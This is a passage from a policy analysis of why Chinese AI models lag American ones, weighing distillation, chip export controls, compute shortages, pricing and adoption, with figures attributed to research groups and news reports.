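| DeepSeek-R1, the original | 37 billion | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 14 billion | 59.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 49.1% |
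| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 33.8% |

Distillation of this kind can work with about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a lab get close to leading models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In the calculation above, needing 2.6 times less compute would shorten the lag from 12 months to the measured seven. Shared ideas and distillation could therefore explain the whole difference, though other combinations of causes would explain it just as well.

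In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that Washington overestimates the role of distillation. R1's efficiency gains came mainly from DeepSeek's own changes to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot also developed its own method for coordinating many agents. Fedasiuk concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

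Kimi K3's weak cyber results may support the accusation that Moonshot copied American models' answers, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The public versions of those models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a company that copied their answers would learn less about that subject. But the results could also be weak because Moonshot put little effort into cyber skills.

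American companies have recently become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account of one model, but it suggests that at least one leading Chinese lab relied on American models' answers enough that losing them helped delay a release.

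### Which explanations export policy would affect

Tighter export rules would most directly affect rented chips. According to McGuire, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The national compute ratio of about 8 already includes such rentals, so they can't explain why Chinese models lag less than that ratio suggests, though they can still matter a great deal to a single company.

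Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. A 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the American frontier on release day as before, because its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The national lag would grow less if another Chinese company released a better model in the meantime. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the November rule on remote access could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

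Chip controls do much less to limit the spread of ideas or distillation. They can't stop researchers from reading papers, and a company needs very little compute to collect Claude's answers. But it needs compute to train on those answers and to do the parts of training that distillation can't replace. McGuire therefore wants to cut Chinese labs off from American chips even if distillation continues. If Burke is right about why Chinese labs developed efficient methods, tighter controls would also give them more reason to look for new ones, which would offset some of the controls' effect.

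Selling China more chips would probably shorten the lag, because Chinese labs could train larger models and run more experiments while continuing to copy American work.

The source of Chinese capabilities also matters for proposals to slow American research. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish capabilities based on China's own compute, talent and data from those based on American models, smuggled chips and other American sources. They argue that the size of the gap after an American slowdown matters more than its size today. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

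### Where a shortage of compute shows

In a spring 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim argued that a shortage of compute would limit China's deployment and experiments more than its best model. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them in large numbers.

He also predicted that China would probably match American models by the end of 2025, but it didn't on Epoch AI's index. His argument about experiments has more support. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. If the companies devoted similar shares of their compute to research, Anthropic could run many more experiments or much larger ones.

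Moonshot's and Z.ai's expected delays are also signs of a shortage, as is a remark by Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". If Tang wants more chips, he has a reason to emphasise the problem, but he also has a reason not to discourage customers and investors.

Prices are less clear evidence. According to McGuire, Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for some versions of their flagship models. The high price could mean that Moonshot lacks chips, or only that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive to run. UK AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If DeepSeek had far more customers than its chips could serve, it would have little reason to charge such low prices,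 unless it values a large user base more than revenue.

### Whether national compute is the right measure

Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete in other areas, especially efficiency, adoption and physical systems such as robots. A country could do well in these without making the world's best model.

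The evidence for Chinese models is strongest on efficiency. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models still do better on the hardest tasks, but a company with a fixed budget may be better off using the cheaper model for most of its work.

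China also has some advantages in adoption. Freedom Frequency cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the share of Americans. Wang adds that Beijing has focused on using AI in manufacturing and that some Chinese researchers see robotics as a better route to general intelligence than improving language models. However, people who are optimistic about AI don't necessarily use it, and robots are still unreliable, with a 12% success rate in real-world tasks according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report.

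Wang once thought China was better placed to win in the long run, since it has ample electricity and a government that can build quickly. He has become more doubtful over the past year, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening.

The spread of open-weight models is a better reason not to judge a country's AI influence by its chips. According to Bresnick, at least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. When an American cloud company runs that model on its own chips in Texas, the compute counts as American by owner, location and user, even though the model is Chinese.

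The share of the world's AI use that goes to Chinese models is uncertain. Fedasiuk says they account for most AI workloads. That seems too high, or at least depends heavily on which services one counts. Chinese models are very popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, but Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's data are misleading because most people who use Claude probably don't go through it.

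Even so, more American chips can increase the use of Chinese models. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but it is too large for an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American companies. The November 2026 rule restricts compute for Chinese firms, so it probably doesn't stop an American company from serving a Chinese model to its own customers. Washington would need a separate rule to prevent that, such as the ban on Chinese models that the administration was reportedly considering in July.
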